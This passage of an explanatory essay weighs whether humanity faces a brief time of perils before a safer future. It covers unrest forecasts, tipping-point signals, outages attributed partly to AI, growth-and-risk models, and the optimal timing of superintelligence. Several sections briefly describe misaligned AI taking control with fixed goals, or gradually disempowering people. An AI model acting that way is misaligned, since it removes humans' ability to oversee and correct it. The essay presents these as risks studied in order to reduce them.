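In *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead*, Perez (2021) doesn't promise improvement either, since she thinks it depends on governments steering investment in the right direction. Her theory also fits poorly with a one-off transition, because the revolutions she describes recur. A golden age would be the fifth of its kind, and a sixth revolution would follow it.

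### A successful forecast of unrest

In 2010 the researcher Peter Turchin predicted that the next decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. He based this on a measure of political stress with three parts:

stress = popular distress × competition within the elite × weakness of the state

Popular distress rises when wages fall behind output per head, when more people live in cities, and when more people are in their twenties. Competition within the elite rises when more people want top positions than the country has to offer. The state is weak when its debt is large and few people trust it. These three parts are multiplied together, so a 30% rise in each more than doubles the total. The parts also raise one another. When wages lag, more of the country's income goes to the rich, more people become rich, and they compete for much the same number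 of powerful jobs.

Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, checked the 2010 forecast of rising unrest against counts of riots and anti-government demonstrations up to 2018. Both rose about tenfold in the United States after 2010, and Britain followed the same pattern. The forecast is more impressive because unrest in these countries had been declining for decades, so extending the trend would have given the wrong answer. They finished their analysis before the protests and riots of 2020.

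Still, this is only one forecast, with two likely outcomes, up or down, and the forecaster helped to assess whether it was right. In the United States after 2010, peaceful demonstrations, which are a normal part of democracy, outnumbered riots by five to one. The timing also fits the theory poorly. Earlier peaks of unrest came at different times in different countries, but after 2010 protests rose almost together in the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Spain. That points to a shared cause, such as the financial crisis of 2008 or the spread of smartphones, at least as much as to pressures that built up separately in each country.

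If Turchin is right, disorder is weaker evidence of a technological transition, because it recurs regularly without one. He and Korotayev list about twenty earlier crises, including the fall of the Roman Republic, the French Revolution and the American Civil War. Periods of unrest typically last 10 to 15 years, though reforms can shorten them. The theory predicts that calm will then return only until the pressures build up again, so it gives no reason to expect a permanently better society.

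### Warnings before a tipping point

Some systems change gradually and then suddenly. A clear lake can absorb fertiliser for years and then turn murky within a season. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described signs that often come before such a shift. The main one is that the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances.

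In a simple model, a fraction a of each period's deviation from normal remains in the next period, and a new random shock with variance σ² arrives every period. If the total variance V has settled down, it satisfies V = a²V + σ², so V = σ²/(1 − a²). As a approaches 1, disturbances last longer and the variance grows without limit, so these are the signs to look for.

| Share of a disturbance left after one period | Share left after ten periods | Total variance, as a multiple of the shocks' variance |
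|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 35% | 5.3 |
| 99% | 90% | 50 |

Swings that grow wider and last longer are some reason to expect a tipping point. These signals have given early warning in experiments. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory bass to a lake in Michigan and detected the signals more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

False alarms are common, though. If the shocks double in size, the variance quadruples even when the system recovers as quickly as ever. A single large shock can also tip a system over without warning. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated stable systems and selected those that collapsed by chance. Many of these showed the warning signs, so a researcher who studies only past collapses will overestimate how well the signs work. Even a test that gave a warning before 80% of collapses and a false alarm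 in 20% of other cases would raise an estimated 10% chance of collapse to only 31%.

Societies are much harder to test than lakes. Carpenter could compare his lake with an untouched one nearby, but there is no second human civilisation to compare with ours. War deaths are an especially unsuitable measure. Clauset finds that the sizes of large wars follow a power law so extreme that their theoretical variance is infinite, so the variance in any finite record never settles. Wider swings in war deaths are therefore normal and don't show that a transition is near.

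The signals also don't indicate what comes next. A lake shows the same warning signs whether it is about to turn clear or murky.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, computer failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. This was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013, according to an analysis by Rohit Krishnan reported in TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026). Some Americans stocked up on water and batteries. The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* suggested that the AI era might be causing "growing pains".

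*Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The official explanations are ordinary and separate: a hidden defect in a network fix at Microsoft, a new router that flooded the air traffic network while a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre, a software bug at JPMorgan, and a faulty update by Apple.

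Senator Josh Hawley said that if this was a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world." How unlikely it was depends on how common big outages are. If they strike independently and hit two large organisations in an average week, the chance of at least one week with seven or more in the 13 years since August 2013 is about 95%. If the average is one a week, the chance is about 6%. There is no agreed definition of a big outage, so it is hard to say which figure is closer. Striking coincidences do happen, such as the FAA's failure grounding flights across the country on Friday 13 November 2026, the day von Foerster's curve reached infinity.

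AI did contribute indirectly. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) notes that Microsoft's monthly security release fixed 1,235 flaws in November, compared with 63 a year earlier, and AI accounts for most of the increase in known flaws across the industry. Technicians must choose between installing a fix quickly, which can break a system, and testing it properly, which leaves the system open to attack for longer. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's network had gone down because of such a fix. AI had helped to find the flaws it was meant to repair, which were in a programming language that many websites use.

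So a few of the outages may be real but small effects of AI progress. They resemble growing pains more than wars do, because they came from work that should make computers safer. But attackers can use AI too, and the computer scientist Justin Cappos told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

We also can't infer much about the trend from one week. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) finds that outages per data centre have fallen for five years in a row, though more slowly recently. But AI services have become less reliable. *Ookla* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2026) counts 51 days of high disruption on AI platforms in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 a year earlier, as far more people and businesses came to depend on them.

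### When calm and chaos both count as proof

Anyone who treats disorder as evidence for a transition has to treat calm as evidence against it, because an estimate that would go up either way should have been higher to begin with. In the example with 1,000 periods, 670 are calm and 40 of those come before a transition, so a calm period should lower the estimate from 10% to 6%. The estimates after disorder and after calm, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the original 10% (0.33 × 18% + 0.67 × 6%).

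People seldom apply this rule. Eisenstein wrote in 2005 that humanity's adolescence was nearly over because its crises were converging. But 2005 was much calmer than the present by the measures of Rustad and of Nord and colleagues, with fewer battle deaths and more countries moving toward democracy than away from it. If conditions in both 2005 and 2026 can be read as signs that adolescence is about to end, neither is evidence for it. Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same news. An opinion piece in Fair Observer describes the arrival of AI as a countdown to human irrelevance or extinction.

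The historian Norman Cohn described a much older version of this pattern in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), his study of religious movements in medieval and Reformation Europe. Their followers expected salvation to come soon, on earth, for the whole community, by supernatural means, and to transform life completely. The transition claim shares all these features except the supernatural means. Many believers also expected a time of troubles just beforehand. The signs included bad rulers, war, famine, plague and comets, so every generation could find some. Cohn thought such movements appealed most to poor people whom rapid economic change had cut off from their old way of life, which may be why the movements often appeared in disordered times. Disorder can therefore lead people to expect a transformation without making one more likely.

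Setting a date doesn't always expose a false belief. In 1534 the prophet Jan Matthys told his followers in the German city of Münster that God would judge the world at Easter. On Easter Sunday he rode out with a few men against the army besieging the city, and the besiegers killed him. His followers accepted a new leader and held out for more than a year.

The resemblance to these movements is a reason for caution, but it can't show that the transition claim is false. People prayed for deliverance from plague for centuries, and antibiotics now cure it. Unlike medieval believers, who had no way to check how close their salvation was, people who make claims about AI can describe a mechanism with measurable steps. For example, the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 will have failed if, by the end of that year, AI can't replace the best human AI researchers and nobody has deliberately slowed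 its development, regardless of any wars or outages. Someone who thinks the transition will also end war could make that claim testable by predicting that battle deaths will fall below a specific number by a specific year.

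## Would humanity be safer once the transition is over?

A change that ended war and poverty would be worth much less if humanity died out soon afterwards. The "time of perils" is the hypothesis that the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there. It is the most precise version of the comparison with adolescence because it replaces "growing up" with the chance of catastrophe in each century.

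Sagan used the phrase "time of perils" in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), where he imagined many planets on which a species discovers science and soon gains the power to destroy itself. Some species limit how they use that power, and the others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries, and that its descendants could then spread through the galaxy. Ord puts the risk of catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century, against one in six from all causes, so he attributes nearly all the danger to people. On each of these accounts, a species gains destructive power before it is wise enough, or has spread to enough worlds, to be safe from it.

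### Four more centuries or eight hundred

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates how much humanity's expected survival time depends on a later fall in risk. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the chance of surviving i more centuries is (1 − r)^i. Adding these chances together gives the expected number of further centuries, (1 − r)/r. At a constant risk of 20% per century, this is only four centuries.

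Now suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to s for good. The expected number becomes

(1 − (1 − r)^N) × (1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × (1 − s)/s

The table gives the expected number of further centuries when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period. Each figure averages the results for a permanently dangerous world and a permanently safe one, weighted by the chance of getting through the dangerous period. If that period lasts one century and the risk is 0.1% per century afterwards, the figure is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 999, or 800.

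| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 2 centuries | 65 | 641 | 6,401 |
| 5 centuries | 35 | 330 | 3,279 |
| 10 centuries | 14 | 111 | 1,077 |
| 20 centuries | 5 | 15 | 119 |
| 50 centuries | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A long future therefore requires a short dangerous period, followed by a very low risk that lasts. If each safe century ended with a 1% chance of returning permanently to a risk of 20%, the expected 800 centuries would shrink to about 76.

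Many people who think extinction is likely also think that preventing it matters more than almost anything else. Thorstad points out that these beliefs are hard to reconcile without a time of perils, a period of high risk followed by much lower risk. Reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18% adds 20 centuries to humanity's expected future if the risk in each later century is 0.1%. If the risk in each later century stays at 20%, the same reduction adds a tenth of a century, because another catastrophe will probably follow soon. This explains why the case for prioritising extinction prevention depends so heavily on the time of perils hypothesis, but it is no reason to believe the hypothesis.

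### Growing rich enough to be careful

The best-developed reason to expect risk to fall comes from economics. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the yearly existential risk depends only on which technologies exist. Humanity passes through each level of technology once, so moving twice as fast halves the time it spends at each level. If a level carries a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving it if it lasts a hundred years and a 95% chance if it lasts fifty.

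Halting technological progress doesn't help in this model, because any constant risk eventually leads to disaster. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37%, and the chance of surviving five thousand is 0.7%. Going back to the technology of 1924 might reduce the risk for a while, but people would then have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

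So far this gives no reason to think that later technologies will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people become willing to give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, because a little more consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. A society might ban a risky process, for instance, or pay to detect new diseases early. Risk can then rise with technology at first and fall later. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality.

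In the model, the yearly risk is proportional to A^α · x^β, where A is the most that people could consume and x is the share of it that they do consume. The exponent α measures how much technology raises risk, and β measures how much restraint lowers it. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only under two conditions:

- β must be greater than α. Actual consumption, C, is A times x, so the risk is also proportional to A^(α−β) · C^β. If β is smaller than α, risk keeps rising with technology unless people get poorer.
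- Extra consumption must lose its appeal quickly enough. Economists measure this with a number γ (gamma), which has to be above 1. If γ is exactly 1, risk falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe, and if γ is lower, risk settles at a constant level.

Most estimates put γ above 1, but nobody has measured α or β for human extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an illustration with γ at 1.5, growth at 2% a year and today's risk at 0.1% a year. The risk peaks about 25 years from now, and in the long run it falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. So even in a model that favours growth, a decade of extra progress may make little difference.

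Pollution is the usual precedent for a danger that rises and then falls. Britain's sulphur dioxide emissions rose for generations and have fallen by more than 95% since 1970. But the people who paid to clean up sulphur were breathing the polluted air themselves, whereas most of the victims of an extinction would live elsewhere or in the future. Carbon dioxide is a closer comparison because it does most of its harm far away and later, and global emissions of it are still near their peak.

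The model also assumes that governments weigh safety against consumption sensibly, and that safety measures keep up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. In that case, humanity might survive if dangerous technology advances slowly, but a large enough acceleration would make catastrophe certain. AI could create this situation if it sped up research while parliaments and regulators kept working at their old pace.

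### When speed itself is the danger

Some technologies are more dangerous to invent than to have. For example, a laboratory that alters a virus might accidentally release it on the first attempt, but the danger ends if the experiment goes well. Jones has compared such inventions to Russian roulette, in which the total danger depends on how many times someone pulls the trigger, not how fast.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover this case by letting the yearly risk rise with the speed of invention to the power ζ (zeta). Inventing m times as fast multiplies the yearly risk by m^ζ but divides the number of years by m, so it multiplies the accumulated risk by m^(ζ−1). The table shows a set of inventions that humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving at the normal pace, assuming safety policy stays the same.

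| ζ | Yearly risk at ten times the pace | Chance of surviving all the inventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 99% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as high | 97% |
| 1 | 10 times as high | 90% |
| 2 | 100 times as high | 35% |

A value above 1 is plausible if new technologies are dangerous in combination, or if people need time to learn from one before they face the next. Better policy could offset some of this. For example, one programme that monitors sewage for new diseases protects against accidents at every laboratory, though each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment.

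Stopping invention would remove the risk that comes from it, but not the risk from technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. Suppose that at today's pace existing technologies contribute 0.08 to the accumulated risk and invention contributes 0.02, with ζ at 2. At m times the pace, the total is 0.08/m + 0.02m. This is lowest at twice today's pace and higher than today's total above four times the pace. At ten times the pace, which some people expect from AI, the chance of survival falls from 90% to 81%.

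In a revised version of the paper, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest pace is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund that bets on AI, so this conclusion suits him, but that doesn't affect whether the mathematics is correct. Readers can easily take the paper's conclusion too far. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, tells executives that people can outrun risk, but it also quotes the paper's explanation that faster growth raises the danger from invention when that danger rises steeply with speed.

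### Wisdom, rivalry and other planets

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall far enough. People who think risk is high today usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Unless they have some further argument, their reasoning suggests that risk will grow.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, and Ord describes it as a young agent that could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither writer explains why these virtues should grow quickly or how much they would reduce risk. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone equally, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, but the fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% in the example above is two-hundredfold. This is only a loose comparison, because risk needn't fall in proportion to how much governments care, and one good treaty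 might remove most of a danger. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from some 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now, which is real progress, though those that remain could still destroy most large cities.

Thorstad objects that an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's economic model treated consumption as the source of risk, whereas the worst dangers come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since changed the model so that technology causes the risk directly, but Thorstad's other objections still apply. Safety research can create new dangers. For example, a rocket that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. And each country would like the others to pay for safety, so together they will probably spend too little.

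Rivalry could be a bigger problem than cost. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft of Aschenbrenner's paper, a commenter argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. The United States and the Soviet Union fit this description, since both became much richer during the decades when they built most of their warheads. Richer people are more willing to pay for safety, but a government that fears its neighbours may think weapons keep its people safe.

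Spreading to other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, which Ord thinks are a tiny part of the risk. Thorstad doubts it would help much against engineered diseases or hostile AI, which could travel with people or by radio. *Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that some settlements might cut themselves off, and that a few survivors would be enough for humanity to have a long future.

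The strength of this reply depends on how many catastrophes can reach everyone. If five settlements each had an independent 20% risk of destruction per century, the chance of losing all five in the same century would be about 0.03%. But if a tenth of that risk came from catastrophes that could reach every settlement at once, a 2% risk per century would remain however many settlements there were, and humanity could expect at most 49 more centuries. Settlement might also create new dangers. The Space Review discusses the political scientist Daniel Deudney's argument that expansion into space belongs in the same category as nuclear war. Even the hopeful view requires the dangerous period to be short, and self-sufficient settlements are probably a long way off.

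### Would AI end the danger?

A common reason to expect a short time of perils is now that AI could end it. Thorstad's paper treats AI as a source of risk but sets this argument aside. A superintelligent system that shared human values could help countries avoid war, design defences against new diseases and warn of mistakes before anyone made them. If one such system or a stable group of them governed the world, rivalry between countries might end too. AI could therefore make humanity safer even if gains in wisdom and wealth came too slowly to do so.

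AI is also the largest single danger in many estimates. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk from AI that doesn't share human values at one in ten over a century, more than half of his total. If the danger came from a single launch with a 10% risk, followed by lasting safety, it would be a temporary time of perils. But if every new generation of AI carried a separate 1% risk, humanity would have only a 61% chance of surviving fifty generations. The danger would end only if the systems stopped changing, or if each one made the next much safer.

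Some harms from AI have no clear end point either, such as the step-by-step loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh compares such accumulating risks to a frog in slowly heating water. People might not notice a crisis, so the usual way of learning from near misses wouldn't work.

AI could also weaken the economic reason for expecting safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that the Kuznets curve depends on people noticing the danger and being able to respond. If AI systems took control first, with fixed goals that underestimated the risk, greater wealth wouldn't lead to greater caution. Jones's weak links also hold back growth but not sabotage, so people might face the new danger before they have much of the extra wealth that is supposed to make them careful.

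### The case for haste

How much danger people should accept from AI depends on what its benefits are. In a 2024 model, Jones imagined AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The model's answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for about 40 years, making people 55 times as rich but accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after less than five years, with a risk of about 4%, because people who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more money.

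Longer lives change the calculation, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people already die every day. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%.

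The 97% threshold depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to about 44% under Bostrom's formulas if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, as in one of his variations. The 97% figure also assumes that AI stops ageing, which medicine has never done.

Waiting can make sense if the risk is falling. With p₀ as the risk today, r as the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ as the yearly death rates before and after the launch, the best wait without discounting is

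t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If the risk halves each year instead, it is about two and a half years. The best wait is short both when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done.

The best launch date depends on how long a person has left to live. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. By the same formula, someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years, while someone with nine years left should want to launch immediately.

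Bostrom expects AI safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests developing it quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He worries that an earlier pause might use up the public's patience, push research into military projects or less careful countries, or let computing power build up and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. These worries are reasonable, but a late pause is hard to arrange too, because the leading company must be far enough ahead to stop, and Bostrom estimates current leads at a few months.

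### The case for delay

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives should wait far longer to launch AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, from 2021, weighs the risk of launching against the other dangers people face in the meantime. If those dangers amount to b a year, and a successful launch would end them, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to b/(b + r), where r is the proportional rate at which that risk falls each year. The table compares the waits in years when b is 0.1%.

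| AI risk today | Best for life expectancy, risk falls 10% a year | Best for human survival, risk falls 10% a year | Best for life expectancy, risk halves yearly | Best for human survival, risk halves yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 16 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 29 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 9.4 | 38 | 3.9 | 8.4 |
| 80% | 14 | 42 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the choice is between delaying AI by eight months and delaying it by 29 years. At today's rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during the longer wait, many of whom AI might have saved. After the shorter wait, there is a 19% chance that AI kills everyone and prevents every later generation, compared with less than 1% after the longer one. More evidence about AI can't settle how to weigh those losses, but the right delay also depends on facts. Delay is useless if safety work makes no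 progress, and if other dangers added up to 1% a year, the best wait for survival would drop from 29 years to 8.

In an introductory note to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he originally meant to analyse how to minimise the risk to humanity's survival, but left this for future work. In another discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote its surgery comparison as a general argument for speed. One reply was that counting only existing people may not be the right view overall, but is part of a fuller one. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

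Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI because they think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds it soon. They disagree with Bostrom largely about the size of the risk, since his model also implies never launching if the risk is close to 100% and isn't falling.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results concern faster progress in every technology at once, so they support speeding up AI less than they may seem to. Speeding up AI alone could bring its dangers sooner without speeding up the defences against them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging research that makes diseases easier to engineer may reduce risk more than changing the overall pace of progress. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise suggests that a few years' head start for protective technologies could be valuable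 if transformative AI is near. A government can provide that head start by paying for vaccine factories and better computer security now, whether or not it can slow AI down.

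## How likely is it that our time is the exceptional one?

If the decisive change is near, people alive today live at a very unusual moment. That would be a striking coincidence if humanity has a long history ahead of it, and several writers treat it as a reason to doubt that the change is near. How strong a reason this is depends heavily on how many people will ever live, which nobody knows.

### How old is humanity?

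PRB, an American population research organisation, estimates in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. The total is now nearly 118 billion. About 7% of them are alive today, and nearly half were born before the year 1. The estimate is rough because there are no population data for more than 99% of human existence, and PRB thinks the true number may be higher.

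Ord's comparison of humanity to a sixteen-year-old relies on a common estimate that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) uses about half a million, which would put our species, at roughly 200,000 years old, two-fifths of the way through its life. Both figures make humanity young only if it lasts about as long as other mammals. The table covers cases where it doesn't, assuming births continue at about today's rate of 135 million a year.

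| Humanity's remaining time | Share of its years already over | Share of its births already over |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.95% | 90% |
| 10,000 years | 95% | 8% |
| 300,000 years (half a million in total) | 40% | 0.3% |
| 800,000 years (a million in total) | 20% | 0.1% |

If humanity dies out in 2126, it is already very old. If it lasts another 10,000 years, most of its years have passed but most of its births are still to come, because far more people are alive now than in the Stone Age.

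The average lifespan of mammal species may also be a poor guide to ours. No other mammal could build nuclear weapons or deflect an asteroid, so our risk of extinction could be much higher or lower than theirs. And if a species faces the same risk every year, its age doesn't affect how much longer it can expect to last. With a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, a species can expect about another million years whether it is new or 900,000 years old.

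### Reasoning from our place in line

In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its age alone. If we observe it at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of its lifetime, in which case its remaining time is between 1/39 of its age and 39 times its age. For a species 200,000 years old, that is between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years.

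More generally, Gott's rule gives a chance of 1/(1 + k) that something will last at least k times as long again. In the newsletter *The Historical Humility Edition*, Noah gives a popular version in which a ten-year-old company will likely reach twenty, but the rule gives that only an even chance.

The rule gives a very different forecast if we count births instead of years. There is then an even chance that fewer than 118 billion more people will be born, which would take less than 900 years at today's rate. The rule doesn't determine which count is right.

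Gott's rule also leaves out everything else we know. Someone who applied it to a one-day-old baby would give the baby a 0.3% chance of reaching its first birthday. We know much less about how long civilisations last than about how long babies live, but we know something about the risks humanity faces.

The doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed in the 1980s, starts with an estimate of how many people will ever live, then adjusts it for our birth rank, or our place in the order of all human births. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the total will be 200 trillion and gives a 1% chance that it will be 200 billion. Roughly 118 billion people have been born before us. If we are equally likely to be anyone who ever lives, a birth rank of about 118 billion is a thousand times as likely if the total is 200 billion. The odds in favour of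 the larger total fall from 99 to 1 to 99 to 1,000, which lowers its probability from 99% to 9%.

The main reply to the doomsday argument is the self-indication assumption, which holds that a person is more likely to exist if more people ever exist. This multiplies the odds of a future with a thousand times as many people by a thousand, which exactly cancels that argument and restores the original 99%. MacAskill accepts this reply. Bostrom has objected that it would make a philosopher almost certain, before anyone had done an experiment, of any theory of physics that implied a trillion times as many people as its rival. Many philosophers reject the assumption because of this implication.

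Some people use the same assumption, that we live at a typical time, without any calculation. *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* (2019) finds several examples in research on cosmology and life in the universe, and argues that the researchers don't properly explain what they mean by it. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer argues that people in 25, 50 or 500 years will almost certainly not see the 2020s as a key turning point. Scott Alexander rejects this conclusion in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, and points out that a century is 0.033% of 300,000 years, not 0.33%. But measuring by years is questionable, because people born in the past century make up about 10% of everyone ever born. If a turning point was equally likely to fall in any past lifetime, it had a one-in-ten chance of falling in that century.

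### What MacAskill means by "influential"

Derek Parfit called our time the hinge of history but did not define the phrase or argue for the claim at length. MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. Investing includes both saving money and recruiting other people who want to do good. On his version of the claim, we are among the most influential people ever, for example in the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live.

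The definition concerns what people could do, so someone in 1910 who could have kept Hitler out of politics, and knew what he would become, was highly influential even if they did nothing. Influence also depends on what people know, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future, but had no way of knowing it, would have lived at a pivotal time without being influential.

MacAskill chose this definition because he wanted to know whether altruists should spend their money now. At a return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so the case for leaving it to later generations is strong unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

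### Two arguments against the hinge

MacAskill's first argument is about starting probabilities. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and a billion people live in each century, ten thousand trillion people are still to come. Settling a thousandth of the galaxy's stars would raise the number to a trillion trillion. A random member of that larger population has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. If only 100 trillion people are to come, the chance is still just one in 100 million.

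Raising the probability of a claim from one in 100 million to one in ten requires evidence that is about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill estimates that this ratio is about three for a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. He doubts that informal arguments about future technology can be three million times as strong as that.

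A shuffled pack of cards always comes out in a very improbable order, but if it comes out perfectly sorted, the better explanation is that nobody shuffled it. MacAskill thinks that people who conclude they live at the hinge of history should likewise suspect their own reasoning, because people notice the events around them more than distant ones. In the third century BC, the adviser Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". The king did unify China, but his dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

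The other argument is that influence has been growing and should continue to. Well-educated Europeans in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. They didn't know about most threats to humanity's survival and couldn't have done anything about them. MacAskill thinks they would have done more good by passing their resources on to us. Even in 1970, nobody had described nuclear winter, and there was little anyone could do about the risks from AI. If knowledge grows as much by 2400 as it has since 1600, people then will be able to spend money better than we can.

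This argument assumes that the best opportunities will still exist when people know enough to use them. If humanity dies out or permanently adopts bad values in the meantime, the extra knowledge will come too late.

### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's hypothesis is different from Parfit's. For Parfit, the hinge was a time when humanity's survival was in doubt. MacAskill's version assumes a vast future, so people who knew they lived at the hinge would have no reason to worry about extinction.

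The obvious way to repair the argument is to require only that the expected number of future people is astronomical, but then the starting probability is no longer tiny. Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. For each possible N, the chance of being among the top million is 1/N, so the overall chance is the average of 1/N, not 1 divided by the average of N, which can be far smaller. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, which is about 13 trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

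The mathematics is right, but nearly all of the increase comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. We are no more likely to be extremely influential and also have a vast future ahead of us. Mogensen's reply therefore supports the fear that humanity is about to end more than it supports the view that a brief transition will lead to a long and happy adulthood.

Mogensen also doubts that influence has been growing in any useful sense. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investing, but seems to count shaping a religion's values in 1600 as spending. If investing meant using resources for the sake of the distant future, which is a natural definition, everything MacAskill recommends would count as investing, because he cares mainly about the distant future. People also can't decide whether to spend or invest from a trend in the value of spending alone. If the value of investing rose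 just as fast, the two would be equally good today.

MacAskill's arguments are also in tension with each other. If influence has always been growing, we are more influential than any earlier generation. But at least 100 billion people have lived, so by the reasoning in his first argument, the chance that we are among the million most influential so far is at most one in 100,000.

### Early people are not random draws

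If we treat ourselves as random members of a vast population, we ignore that we already know roughly where we are in it. If that population ever exists, we are among its earliest members, and people can affect only those who come after them.

MacAskill replies that being early makes little difference to a person's influence, because the first person ever to live has only twice as many people ahead of them as the person in the middle. That is correct if influence is proportional to the number of later lives, but not if some events can happen only once. Nobody would be left to have influence after an extinction, and later people could not undo values that one group had permanently imposed.

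Ord made this objection in the discussion below MacAskill's 2019 blog post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. He uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event hasn't happened in n periods, and we know nothing else about how likely it is, its chance of happening in the next period is 1/(n + 2). Humanity has existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so the chance for this century is one in 2,002. Ord prefers to count people rather than years, since more people means more chances for something decisive to happen, which raises his estimate to about one in 20. He notes that Gott's rule leads to the same kind of starting probability.

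The 2019 post gives two rough starting probabilities that this is the most influential century: one in a million, or one in 100,000 if only the first tenth of civilisation's history is considered. MacAskill supposes that people in the most influential century would certainly see evidence of it, and that people at other times would have a 1% chance of seeing equally strong evidence. On these assumptions, the evidence we see multiplies the odds by 100. The table applies this factor to both starting probabilities.

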